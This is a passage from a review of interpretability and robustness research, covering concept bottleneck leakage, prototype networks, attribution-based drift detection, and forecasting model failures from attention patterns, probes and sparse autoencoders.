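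Stability is a useful criterion here because the researchers not only measured the scores but also changed the head. Stability would not have exposed the scanner marker, which stays legible on a blurry scan. Pruning by stability could even remove lesion size and keep the marker.

### Matched models and generated pictures

Earlier research on small, deliberate changes reached opposite conclusions about concept models. In 2023, Sanchit Sinha and colleagues found that attackers could easily change the concept scores. In 2024, Bader Rasheed and colleagues found that concept models kept more of their accuracy than standard models under weak and moderate attacks. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable but Fragile?*, argue that the two groups measured different things. An attack can lower the score for "red wings" from 0.9 to 0.3 without changing the predicted species if other concepts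 carry enough weight, so a model's answer can be robust even when its explanation isn't.

To separate the possibilities, they used an image generator, a network that turns a list of numbers called a latent code into a picture. They gave the generator its own layer of concepts, which let them alter the pictures in two ways. A geometric perturbation adds a little noise to the latent code, which changes the picture gradually. A semantic perturbation switches some concepts on or off before the generator draws the picture. They fed the results to a standard classifier and a concept model with the same underlying network, and measured

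prediction flip rate = share of pictures whose predicted class changes

On generated birds, the concept model's predictions flipped slightly more often than the standard model's at every strength of both perturbations. With the weakest noise, the rates were 31.4% for the concept model and 27.1% for the standard one. With five of the fifteen concepts switched, they were 80.1% and 77.7%. Only the second difference remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for nine comparisons.

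But a flip can be correct. If the generator changes a bird's wings, beak and breast, the new picture may show a different species, in which case a good classifier should change its answer. A classifier that gave the same answer to every picture would have a flip rate of zero. The test also used only pictures on which the two models initially agreed, and it treated their shared answer as correct.

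The flip rate describes typical changes. For the worst case, Zhang, Hu and colleagues calculated a certified radius. They add random noise to the latent code many times and take the class that the model predicts most often. If σ is the size of the noise and p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the most common and second most common class, then

certified radius = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the function Φ used for the diagnosis model. No change to the latent code smaller than this radius can alter the majority answer. With σ = 0.1, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the radius is 0.128. In practice, the researchers estimated the probabilities from 1,000 noisy copies and used cautious bounds. On the birds at this noise level, the average radius was 0.103 for the standard model and 0.092 for the concept model. The guarantee applies to the majority vote over noisy copies, not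 to a single prediction by the original model.

Deliberate attacks gave a different result. The table shows the share of generated birds on which each model kept its original answer.

| What the attacker changes | Attack strength | Standard model | Concept model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent code | 0.01 | 29.5% | 37.5% |
| Latent code | 0.03 | 8.0% | 23.5% |
| Generator's concepts | 0.01 | 72.0% | 60.5% |
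| Generator's concepts | 0.03 | 44.0% | 41.0% |

The concept model was more robust to attacks on the latent code but less robust to attacks on concepts. This is plausible because its predictions depend on concepts by design. Someone who tested only one type of attack could conclude that bottlenecks improve robustness or that they reduce it, depending on which type they chose.

The results also depended on the task. On a data set with ten easily distinguished classes, such as cars and birds, neither model's predictions changed much. When Zhang, Hu and colleagues added ten similar classes, the concept model was more stable under latent noise, with a flip rate of 7.4% against 9.9% for the other model in one comparison. They suggest that bottlenecks are especially useful when classes are similar. But when they used a different underlying network, the concept model's predictions flipped more often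 (12.2% against 9.1%), which weakens that suggestion.

### Information that leaks into concept scores

A concept score can contain information about the class that its name does not suggest, which researchers call leakage. For example, scores of 0.91 and 0.97 both mean "black wings", but the head can use the difference to distinguish two species. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) showed that leakage can occur even when developers train the scores without the class labels, as happened with the blurry scans.

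Joint training can make leakage much worse. Suppose a diagnosis model receives the exact lesion size and displays a single concept score, labelled "lesion size", which it computes as x₁ + 1.5x₂. The head doubles this score, so the model computes 2x₁ + 3x₂, just as the original diagnosis model does. It therefore fails in the same way at the second hospital, but a doctor who checked its concepts would see only "lesion size" and not the marker.

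*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) looked for leakage in the bird data. Classifiers were first trained on only the human annotations of each photograph, not the image. The best identified the species with 37.5% accuracy, while a jointly trained bottleneck model reached 72.6%. This gap does not prove leakage, because the annotations contain errors and a network may detect shades of colour that a yes-or-no label cannot express.

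But further tests showed that much of the information came from the wrong place. When the concept scores were trained on small patches of the picture instead of the whole, the accuracy of identifying species using only those scores fell from 72% to 43%. Adding species labels to the training raised species accuracy to 55% but lowered the accuracy of the concepts themselves from 90% to 71%.

The labels in the standard version of this data set encourage the problem. Koh and colleagues gave all birds of a species the same concept labels, chosen by majority vote, to remove errors. A network can therefore get every concept right by recognising the species and outputting its labels, even if the bird's tail is outside the picture. Saralajew and colleagues found that patch-based models trained on these labels often predicted body, wing and tail concepts from the head. Models trained on labels for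 individual photographs relied less on the head.

This also matters for the background experiment, which used the same kind of labels. Since each species had its own background in training, a network could in principle have predicted every concept from the background. The bottleneck made this harder to learn than a direct link from background to species, but did not rule it out.

### Corrections that fail on shifted data

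If a plain bottleneck leaks, a person can still correct individual predictions. The diseased patient from the first section has a lesion size of 1.2 and a marker of −1. The leaky model displays a lesion score of −0.3 and predicts no disease. If a doctor measures the lesion and enters 1.2, this replaces the incorrect score and removes the marker's contribution, and the total becomes +2.4. If doctors did this for every patient, the model would be 84.1% accurate at both hospitals.

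Correcting concept scores works less reliably if the head has learned to predict from distorted scores. In one of Koh and colleagues' knee X-ray models, trained with a small λ, replacing the concept scores with the correct values slightly increased the error.

Many newer designs have a more serious weakness because they deliberately let information bypass the concepts. Developers add the bypass because concept lists are often incomplete. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) trained models on bird pictures with only a quarter of the usual concepts. A plain bottleneck was 56.5% accurate, while a concept embedding model, which represents each concept by a long list of numbers computed from the picture, was 74.4% accurate.

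When the pictures change, the information in the bypass can become misleading, and correcting the concepts does not remove it. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this leakage poisoning. Suppose a diagnosis model computes 2 × lesion score + 3 × bypass, and the bypass carries the marker. At the first hospital, it is 96.0% accurate, far better than a plain bottleneck limited to lesion size. At the second, its accuracy would be 65.1% even if doctors entered the exact lesion size for every patient.

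The researchers observed this pattern after adding speckles of noise to pictures. In a plain bottleneck, correcting a concept replaces its score with a fixed value that is the same for clean and noisy pictures, so accuracy on noisy pictures approaches accuracy on clean ones as people correct more concepts. In the concept embedding model, part of each concept's list of numbers still came from the noisy picture, and accuracy remained much lower even after a simulated expert had corrected every concept.

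Occlusion tests by Saralajew and colleagues point to the same weakness. When they blurred the part of the bird that a concept describes, the concept embedding model changed its predicted species in 19.4% of cases. But its score for that concept fell by an average of only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a person watching the scores would have had little reason to correct anything.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues propose a model called MixCEM, which reduces the bypass when a concept prediction is uncertain:

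concept code = fixed code + (1 − H) × code from the picture

H is the entropy of the predicted probability. It is 0 when the prediction is certain and 1 when the probability is 50%. Noisy pictures tend to produce uncertain predictions, so the model falls back on the fixed code. On bird pictures with 5% of pixels corrupted and an incomplete concept list, MixCEM was 29.7% accurate before any corrections, compared with 24.1% for the concept embedding model. MixCEM also gained much more from corrections on most tasks.

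Uncertainty is a weaker safeguard against a correlation shift. A scanner marker is as clear at the second hospital as at the first, so the model may remain confident. At a predicted probability of 98%, H is about 0.14, so 86% of the code from the picture gets through. MixCEM still outperformed similar models when the backgrounds behind birds changed, perhaps because its training also requires the fixed codes to predict the class without the bypass. With the full list of concepts and no corrections, however, a different concept model did better. People can also correct only what they can see. If a scan is too blurry for a doctor to measure the lesion, none of these designs can benefit from the doctor's knowledge.

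### Prototypes that only look similar

Researchers have tested prototype networks less often under shift, and the results so far are not encouraging. Zhang, Hu and colleagues tested one on generated images of birds, and its predictions flipped more often than a standard network's under each of the four perturbations they report. Under medium-strength latent noise, for example, 44.0% of its predictions flipped, compared with 39.2% of the standard network's.

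Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, examined whether prototypes explain what such networks do. They replaced the stored bird patches in several trained networks with patches from photographs of cars. The best network then identified 85.7% of birds correctly, down from 87.2%. In another, the explanation for one picture matched the bird's eye to a headlight. Similarities in the networks' internal codes were evidently enough to classify birds, but they did not correspond to anything a birdwatcher would accept as a reason.

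With bird patches, the same kind of match would probably have looked convincing. A reader who sees two black wings side by side naturally assumes the network compared wings, although it may have compared only their colour. Baniecki and Biecek also showed that someone who controls a network's training can make a small mark in the picture change the network's answer while its explanation stays nearly the same. An auditor who relied on the explanations could miss the manipulation.

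Baniecki and Biecek also found a failure that involved no manipulation. One prototype network was designed to abstain when a picture resembled none of its prototypes. They trained versions of it on skin lesions and bone X-rays, then tested them on pictures of birds. The networks treated about 65% of the bird pictures as familiar and never abstained.

Concept bottleneck models are less exposed to this kind of substitution because they use concepts that people have labelled. If a model reports "black wings" for a white bird, a person can see the error. Leakage limits this advantage, because a concept score can be correct about wing colour and still carry other information.

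### Shifts that a bottleneck can help with

The case for a bottleneck is strongest under a correlation shift when the concepts exclude the shortcut and each concept appears with many versions of the shortcut in training. The birds on new backgrounds met both conditions. If the concept list includes the shortcut, the head will use it. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) tested this with models that distinguish water birds from land birds. Their concepts described backgrounds as well as birds, and the models learned to associate water with water birds. Retraining a linear model on the bird concepts alone raised its accuracy by about 13 points in each of the two groups where it had done worst.

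Deleting the weights for background concepts without retraining made one model 39.7 points more accurate on land birds over water but 53.2 points less accurate on water birds over water. The remaining weights had never been trained to identify water birds without the background concepts.

A concept bottleneck gives no protection if the relationship between the concepts and the answer changes. The pneumonia model that treated asthma as a sign of low risk would have made the same mistake even with a perfectly accurate concept score for asthma. A doctor could notice the weight on asthma and edit it, as with an additive model, but correcting an individual patient's asthma score would not help.

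For noise, blur and other damage to the input, the Mannheim results favour a linear probe over any of the three concept models. For deliberate attacks, whether a concept model helps depends on what the attacker can change, and adversarial training addresses small perturbations more directly. A developer who wants a bottleneck for its robustness should first list the shortcuts likely to fail, check that the concept list excludes them, and compare the finished model with a standard one on data where those shortcuts fail.

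## Forecasting failure from explanations and model internals

Measuring a performance drop requires correct answers for the shifted data, which often arrive late. A bank, for example, may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays a loan. Explanations would be valuable evidence about robustness if they could help predict failure before the answers arrived. Researchers have looked for early signs of failure in feature attributions and in the internal workings of neural networks.

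### Drift alarms built from attributions

Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation Shift*, proposed an alarm for tabular data that needs no answers for the new cases:

1. Train the model as usual, then compute SHAP attributions for held-back cases from the familiar data.
2. Compute SHAP attributions for the new cases.
3. Train a second classifier, the detector, to tell from a case's attributions whether it is familiar or new.
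4. Measure the detector's AUC on cases it was not trained on.

An AUC near 0.5 means the detector cannot distinguish new cases from familiar ones. A higher value means the model is using its features differently on the new cases. The detector is a logistic regression, so its coefficients also show which features account for the change.

SHAP attributions add up to the prediction minus the average prediction, so two different predictions must have different attributions. But attributions can also change when predictions do not. The first three rows of the table are examples from Mougan and colleagues. The fourth is the earlier example of the pneumonia model that treated asthma as a sign of low risk.

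| What changes | Each input on its own | Predictions | Attributions | Rule linking inputs to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two features become correlated, and the answer depends on their product | Same | Different | Different | Same |
| A feature the model ignores shifts | Different | Same | Same | Same |
| Two features swap ranges, and the answer is their sum | Different | Same | Different | Same |
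| Hospitals stop sending asthma patients to intensive care | Same | Same | Same | Different |

In the first example, statistical tests on 50,000 cases detected no change in either input (p = 0.33 and 0.60) but a clear change in the attributions (p below 10⁻¹⁴⁰). The second example would set off a false alarm in a system that monitored inputs. In all of the first three examples, however, a model that had learned the rule well could remain accurate. In the fourth, more asthma patients would die than the model predicted, but monitoring of this kind would not raise an alarm.

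The advantage in the first example is only over monitors that check one feature at a time, since monitors that examined the inputs jointly also detected that kind of change. *FMMO* (2026) runs a joint input monitor alongside SHAP, partly because attributions for individual cases may miss dependencies across the population. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) extends the original detector to LIME.

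The choice of detector also matters. In the diagnosis model, 2x₁ + 3x₂, lesion size and the scanner marker have opposite signs for 19% of patients at the first hospital and 50% at the second. A detector that flags opposite signs would have an AUC of about 0.65. A logistic regression on the two attributions would have an AUC of 0.5, because any weighted sum of them is symmetric around zero at both hospitals. Monitoring the inputs jointly would work as well as monitoring the attributions jointly, because the attributions in this model are the inputs multiplied by 2 and 3.

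An alarm also does not show whether accuracy has risen or fallen. Suppose another hospital sees clearer cases, with lesion sizes centred on 2 and −2 instead of 1 and −1. The attributions would change greatly, and the model's accuracy would rise from 96.0% to 98.4%.

Mougan and colleagues also tested the detector on US census data, using a model trained on 2014 data from California to predict whether people commute for more than 20 minutes. Among the 2018 data sets, the detector's AUC was closest to its level on familiar data for California and furthest from it for Puerto Rico, where citizenship status contributed most to the difference. The AUC ranks places by how differently the model uses its features, which may not match how often the model is wrong. They acknowledge that their method cannot predict a loss of accuracy, because nobody can tell whether the relationship between features and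 outcomes has changed without labels for the new data.

*Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (2024) addresses more directly whether drift harms performance, by estimating how much each shifted feature affects it. The method's estimates are checked by shifting features back and seeing whether performance recovers. This check requires correct answers, so it can validate the method on past shifts but not on the one a hospital is facing now.

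### Attention patterns that predicted a rule

Drift alarms can only go off after new data arrives. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) tried to predict how a model would handle unfamiliar inputs from only the way it processed familiar ones.

They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. Two rules fitted the training data perfectly. Under the counting rule, a string is valid if it has equally many opening and closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires that closing brackets never outnumber opening ones at any point, reading from the left. The test strings, such as `())(`, had equal numbers of each but were not properly nested, so a model's answers showed which rule it had learned.

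The models differed in depth, width, starting weights, the order of the training data and weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. All were at least 99% accurate on familiar strings. On unfamiliar strings, 66 always followed the counting rule and 28 followed the nesting rule at least 90% of the time. Another 18 only checked whether the first bracket was an opening one. These 18 did not use that check on familiar strings, where it would have given wrong answers, so no ordinary test could have revealed it.

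Attention heads in a transformer assign a weight to each earlier position in the text and use these weights to gather information. Li and colleagues looked for heads whose weights separated positions where closing brackets so far outnumbered opening ones from all other positions. In `())(`, only the third position qualifies. They counted a head as "hierarchical" if it made this separation on at least 80% of the relevant familiar strings.

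Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head mostly followed the nesting rule on unfamiliar strings, but only 68% of the models that mostly followed the rule had such a head. Li and colleagues then compared three ways of predicting which held-out models would fall into the nesting group.

| Basis for the prediction | AUC, familiar training settings | AUC, unfamiliar training settings |
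|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, width and weight decay only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

A developer who had already trained similar models would do better to look at the training settings and ignore the attention patterns. The patterns were more useful when the combination of depth and weight decay was new, although only six combinations could be scored.

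A second experiment used 79 language models that turned statements into questions. The correct rule moves the main verb's auxiliary, so "My dog who doesn't sing does dance" becomes "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?" A model that moves the first auxiliary instead would begin with "Doesn't". Again, the training sentences fitted both rules. Of the 59 models with an attention head that focused on the main verb's auxiliary, 76% followed the correct rule on unfamiliar sentences. The reported figures imply that about 40% of the models without such a head also did, and about 67% of all 79 models. The head therefore helps predict whether a model will follow the correct rule, but much less than the 76% figure alone might suggest.

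### Forecasting a rule without causing it

Li and colleagues tested whether the bracket models relied on these patterns by forcing every head to spread its attention evenly. The effect depended on the kind of hierarchical head a model had. Models whose heads consistently focused on the violations then followed the nesting rule less often. Models with "sign-matching" heads, which focus on violations only if the string ends in one, followed the rule more often, so their attention pattern had been suppressing the rule it was associated with.

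However, Li and colleagues sorted the heads for that comparison by their behaviour on the unfamiliar strings. A forecaster would have only the familiar strings, and when the researchers sorted the heads by their behaviour on those, removing the patterns of either kind tended to weaken the nesting rule. A quarter of the sign-matching heads switched to focusing on violations when the strings were unfamiliar. The question experiment gives simpler evidence that a pattern can forecast a rule without causing it. Disabling the relevant heads in all 59 models changed the models' use of the correct rule by less than one percentage point on average.

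Such a pattern would fail faithfulness tests as an explanation, because removing it does not have the expected effect. Li and colleagues argue that it can still be useful, just as geneticists learn from traits that occur together without one causing the other. This is true for forecasting failures but not for repairing them, because an engineer who strengthened sign-matching heads to encourage nesting might discourage it instead.

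A forecast based on correlation may itself rely on a shortcut. The pattern it uses works while models are trained in similar ways, much as the scanner marker works at the first hospital. AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.73 under unfamiliar settings, which suggests that this is already a problem among small transformers trained on a single task.

*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) provides the best case for causal features. The researchers predicted whether individual answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model would be correct. Their main method first finds a part of the model's internal state that controls the answer. It then copies that part from the model's run on the input being tested into its runs on other inputs. If the model's answers in those runs reliably switch to its answer for the tested input,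 the method predicts that this answer is correct.

This method did best on 8 of 10 shifted tasks. In one, the model had to complete a sentence with the right person's name, and the researchers changed the language of the names. The method had an AUC of 0.997 on this task, compared with 0.767 for the model's confidence and 0.607 for an ordinary classifier trained on the model's internal state. Causal methods did not always do better than confidence, and they need a good account of how the model solves the task, which researchers rarely have for open-ended work.

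Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, applied the idea to language models that judge computer programs. It helped with one of two models. In some layers of the other, copying the chosen part changed the model's verdict as intended at least 91% of the time. Under distribution shift, however, that part predicted whether the verdict was right no better than a random part of the same size. A feature that controls an output is therefore not necessarily a good predictor of whether the output is correct.

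### Probes against the model's own confidence

A probe is an ordinary classifier trained on a network's internal activations. Running one takes little compute because the model has already computed the activations. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained more than 2,000 probes to identify unreliable answers. They kept the test questions fixed and made the training data less and less similar to those questions. The table shows scores for short answers from Llama 3.1 8B, where 1 is a perfect ranking of answers by reliability and 0 is chance. The baseline is the probability the model assigned to its own answer.

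| Probe's training data | Middle-layer probe | Model's own probability |
|---|---|---|
| Same data set as the test | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Several other data sets, same and different tasks | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| One other data set, same task | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| Several data sets, different task | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| One data set, different task | 0.32 | 0.57 |

On short answers, only one method ever beat the baseline after a shift, by 0.02. The baseline stays constant because it uses no training data, so the table does not show that a model's confidence stays reliable under every shift in the questions themselves. On long answers, the baseline was useless and most probes fell close to chance.

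Probes trained on each data set separately still worked, so the activations still contained the information. The link between activations and correctness had changed, which is a correlation shift inside the model. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* also criticises earlier research because 54% of the papers surveyed tested only one type of shift and 46% left out strong baselines that need no training.

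Campos and colleagues also changed the test data, training probes on programs in one language and testing them on programs in another. The table gives the AUC for predicting whether the model had judged a program correctly.

| Method | Qwen3-Coder, same language | Qwen3-Coder, new language | gpt-oss, same language | gpt-oss, new language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's confidence | 0.644 | 0.643 | 0.542 | 0.536 |
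| Ordinary probe | 0.761 | 0.668 | 0.774 | 0.668 |
| Probe on causal features | 0.758 | 0.728 | 0.713 | 0.646 |

Confidence had by far the smallest drop, but it was the least accurate in every column. Changing the type of programming task hurt the probes more. For Qwen3-Coder, an ordinary probe trained on programming contests scored 0.480 on practical tasks, slightly worse than guessing, while confidence scored 0.552.

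Some results are more favourable. *Legible Failures* (2026) fitted a probe once, then tested it with new vocabulary, new distracting text and more interfering information. The probe beat the model's confidence for all six models under each shift, by an average of 0.100. These were fairly narrow changes to one kind of task. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes in commercial use perform poorly on long inputs and multi-turn conversations.

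### Sparse autoencoder features

A probe's weights are hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, and people or language models then try to name each feature. If the features matched general concepts, they might carry over to new data better than raw activations do.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared probes built from sparse autoencoder features with ordinary logistic regression on the raw activations, using 113 data sets and shifted versions of eight. Logistic regression generalised better overall. One feature, described as detecting mentions of living rooms, identified the phrase with an AUC of 0.99 in English but 0.64 after the text was translated into French. The feature was not active on the French phrase at all, so its label was too broad.

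Finding the right feature is also difficult. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, looked for features that indicate whether a question can be answered from the information given. On familiar data, the best features were about 80% accurate and ordinary probes about 90%. Both performed inconsistently on other data sets. Some features did work on those data sets, but a search on the original data did not find them.

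*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) shows that both approaches can also fail on new combinations of familiar concepts. In a toy example, concepts 1 and 2 appeared together in training, as did 2 and 3, but the autoencoder could not recover the pair 1 and 3. Computing the best combination of features separately for each input recovered the pair.

Results with images are better. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reports that classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features generalised to shifted images better than classifiers built on the original activations. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) found that the features gave the best average detection of unfamiliar images on two networks. A classifier may still label an unfamiliar image correctly, so detecting one is not the same as predicting an error.

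### Concepts and outlier features in CLIP

A model that has learned more human concepts might cope better with change. Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *Interpreting CLIP* with 39 image models, including many versions of CLIP. They compared the models' accuracy on ImageNet photographs and on five shifted sets, one of which contained sketches. Versions of CLIP trained on large, varied collections of captioned pictures were the most robust. Models trained only on ImageNet typically lost more than half of their accuracy.

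The researchers used labelled pictures to test each model for 1,197 concepts, such as "street" and "swirly". A model encoded a concept if some direction in its activations picked out that concept's pictures with an average precision of at least 0.9. The robust CLIP models encoded more concepts than the models trained to classify ImageNet photographs, but some fragile CLIP models, trained on captioned ImageNet pictures, encoded about as many as the robust ones. The number of concepts therefore seems to reflect learning from captions. Encoding many concepts also did not make the CLIP models easy to interpret, because in most of them a single direction encoded more than ten concepts on average.

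A cruder statistic worked better. In many of the robust models, a few activations were far larger than the rest. Kurtosis measures this:

kurtosis = average over pictures and features of ((activation − mean) / standard deviation)⁴

Kurtosis is calculated here using the mean and standard deviation of all the activations for one picture. It is 3 for normally distributed activations and 510 for 512 activations when only one is nonzero. Values far above 3 occurred only in robust models. A lower value does not show that a model lacks robustness, because CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet lost their outlier activations but kept some of their robustness.

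Crabbé and colleagues suggest that large and varied training data produce both the outliers and the robustness. If so, adding outliers to a fragile model would not make it more robust. The indicator can be computed without shifted data, but it does not show why a model classifies a picture as it does. It applies to shifts away from ImageNet, and the researchers leave other kinds of shift to future work.

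### Labelled tests and the case for interpretation as evaluation

When correct answers are available for shifted data, testing the model on that data is usually simpler and more informative than any of these methods. With correct diagnoses for 50 patients at the second hospital, an assessor would typically estimate the diagnosis model's accuracy at 65%, give or take 13 points. This estimate is precise enough to rule out the 96% measured at the first hospital. Estimating an accuracy of 96% to within 2 points would take about 370 patients.

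The bracket experiment also shows how hard it is for a forecast to improve on a test. Li and colleagues could define a hierarchical head only because they knew the two rival rules, and anyone who knows the rules can write `())(` and run the model on it. Forecasts from internals would be more valuable for failures that nobody has thought to test for, but these experiments do not show that forecasts can find them. A more realistic use of forecasts is to decide which cases to check first. Campos and colleagues propose this for code, where running a program's tests takes far more resources than reading a probe.

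In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators should examine mechanisms as well as outputs, because two models can have the same benchmark score while one reasons soundly and the other uses shortcuts. They would count an interpretation as evaluation if its claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. Such an interpretation could help people fix known faults, detect bad reasoning behind correct answers and anticipate failures.

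One example is a translation model that turns "the doctor" into a masculine noun in Spanish. If every doctor in the training data is male and every man is a doctor, a neuron that is active for these cases might represent either the profession or the gender. Only the first would mean that the model is biased. Sentences like those in the training data can't be used to tell which it is, so someone has to test the model on sentences about female doctors or men with other jobs.

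The example supports Lee and colleagues' standards, but it also shows that interpretation cannot replace shifted data, because evaluators need such data to check the interpretation. Lee and colleagues concede that current causal methods and sparse autoencoders often fall short. They cite a refusal feature that researchers found in chat data but that failed to carry over to ordinary web text. The living-room feature falls short in the same way, as its label was falsifiable and a French translation was enough to refute it.
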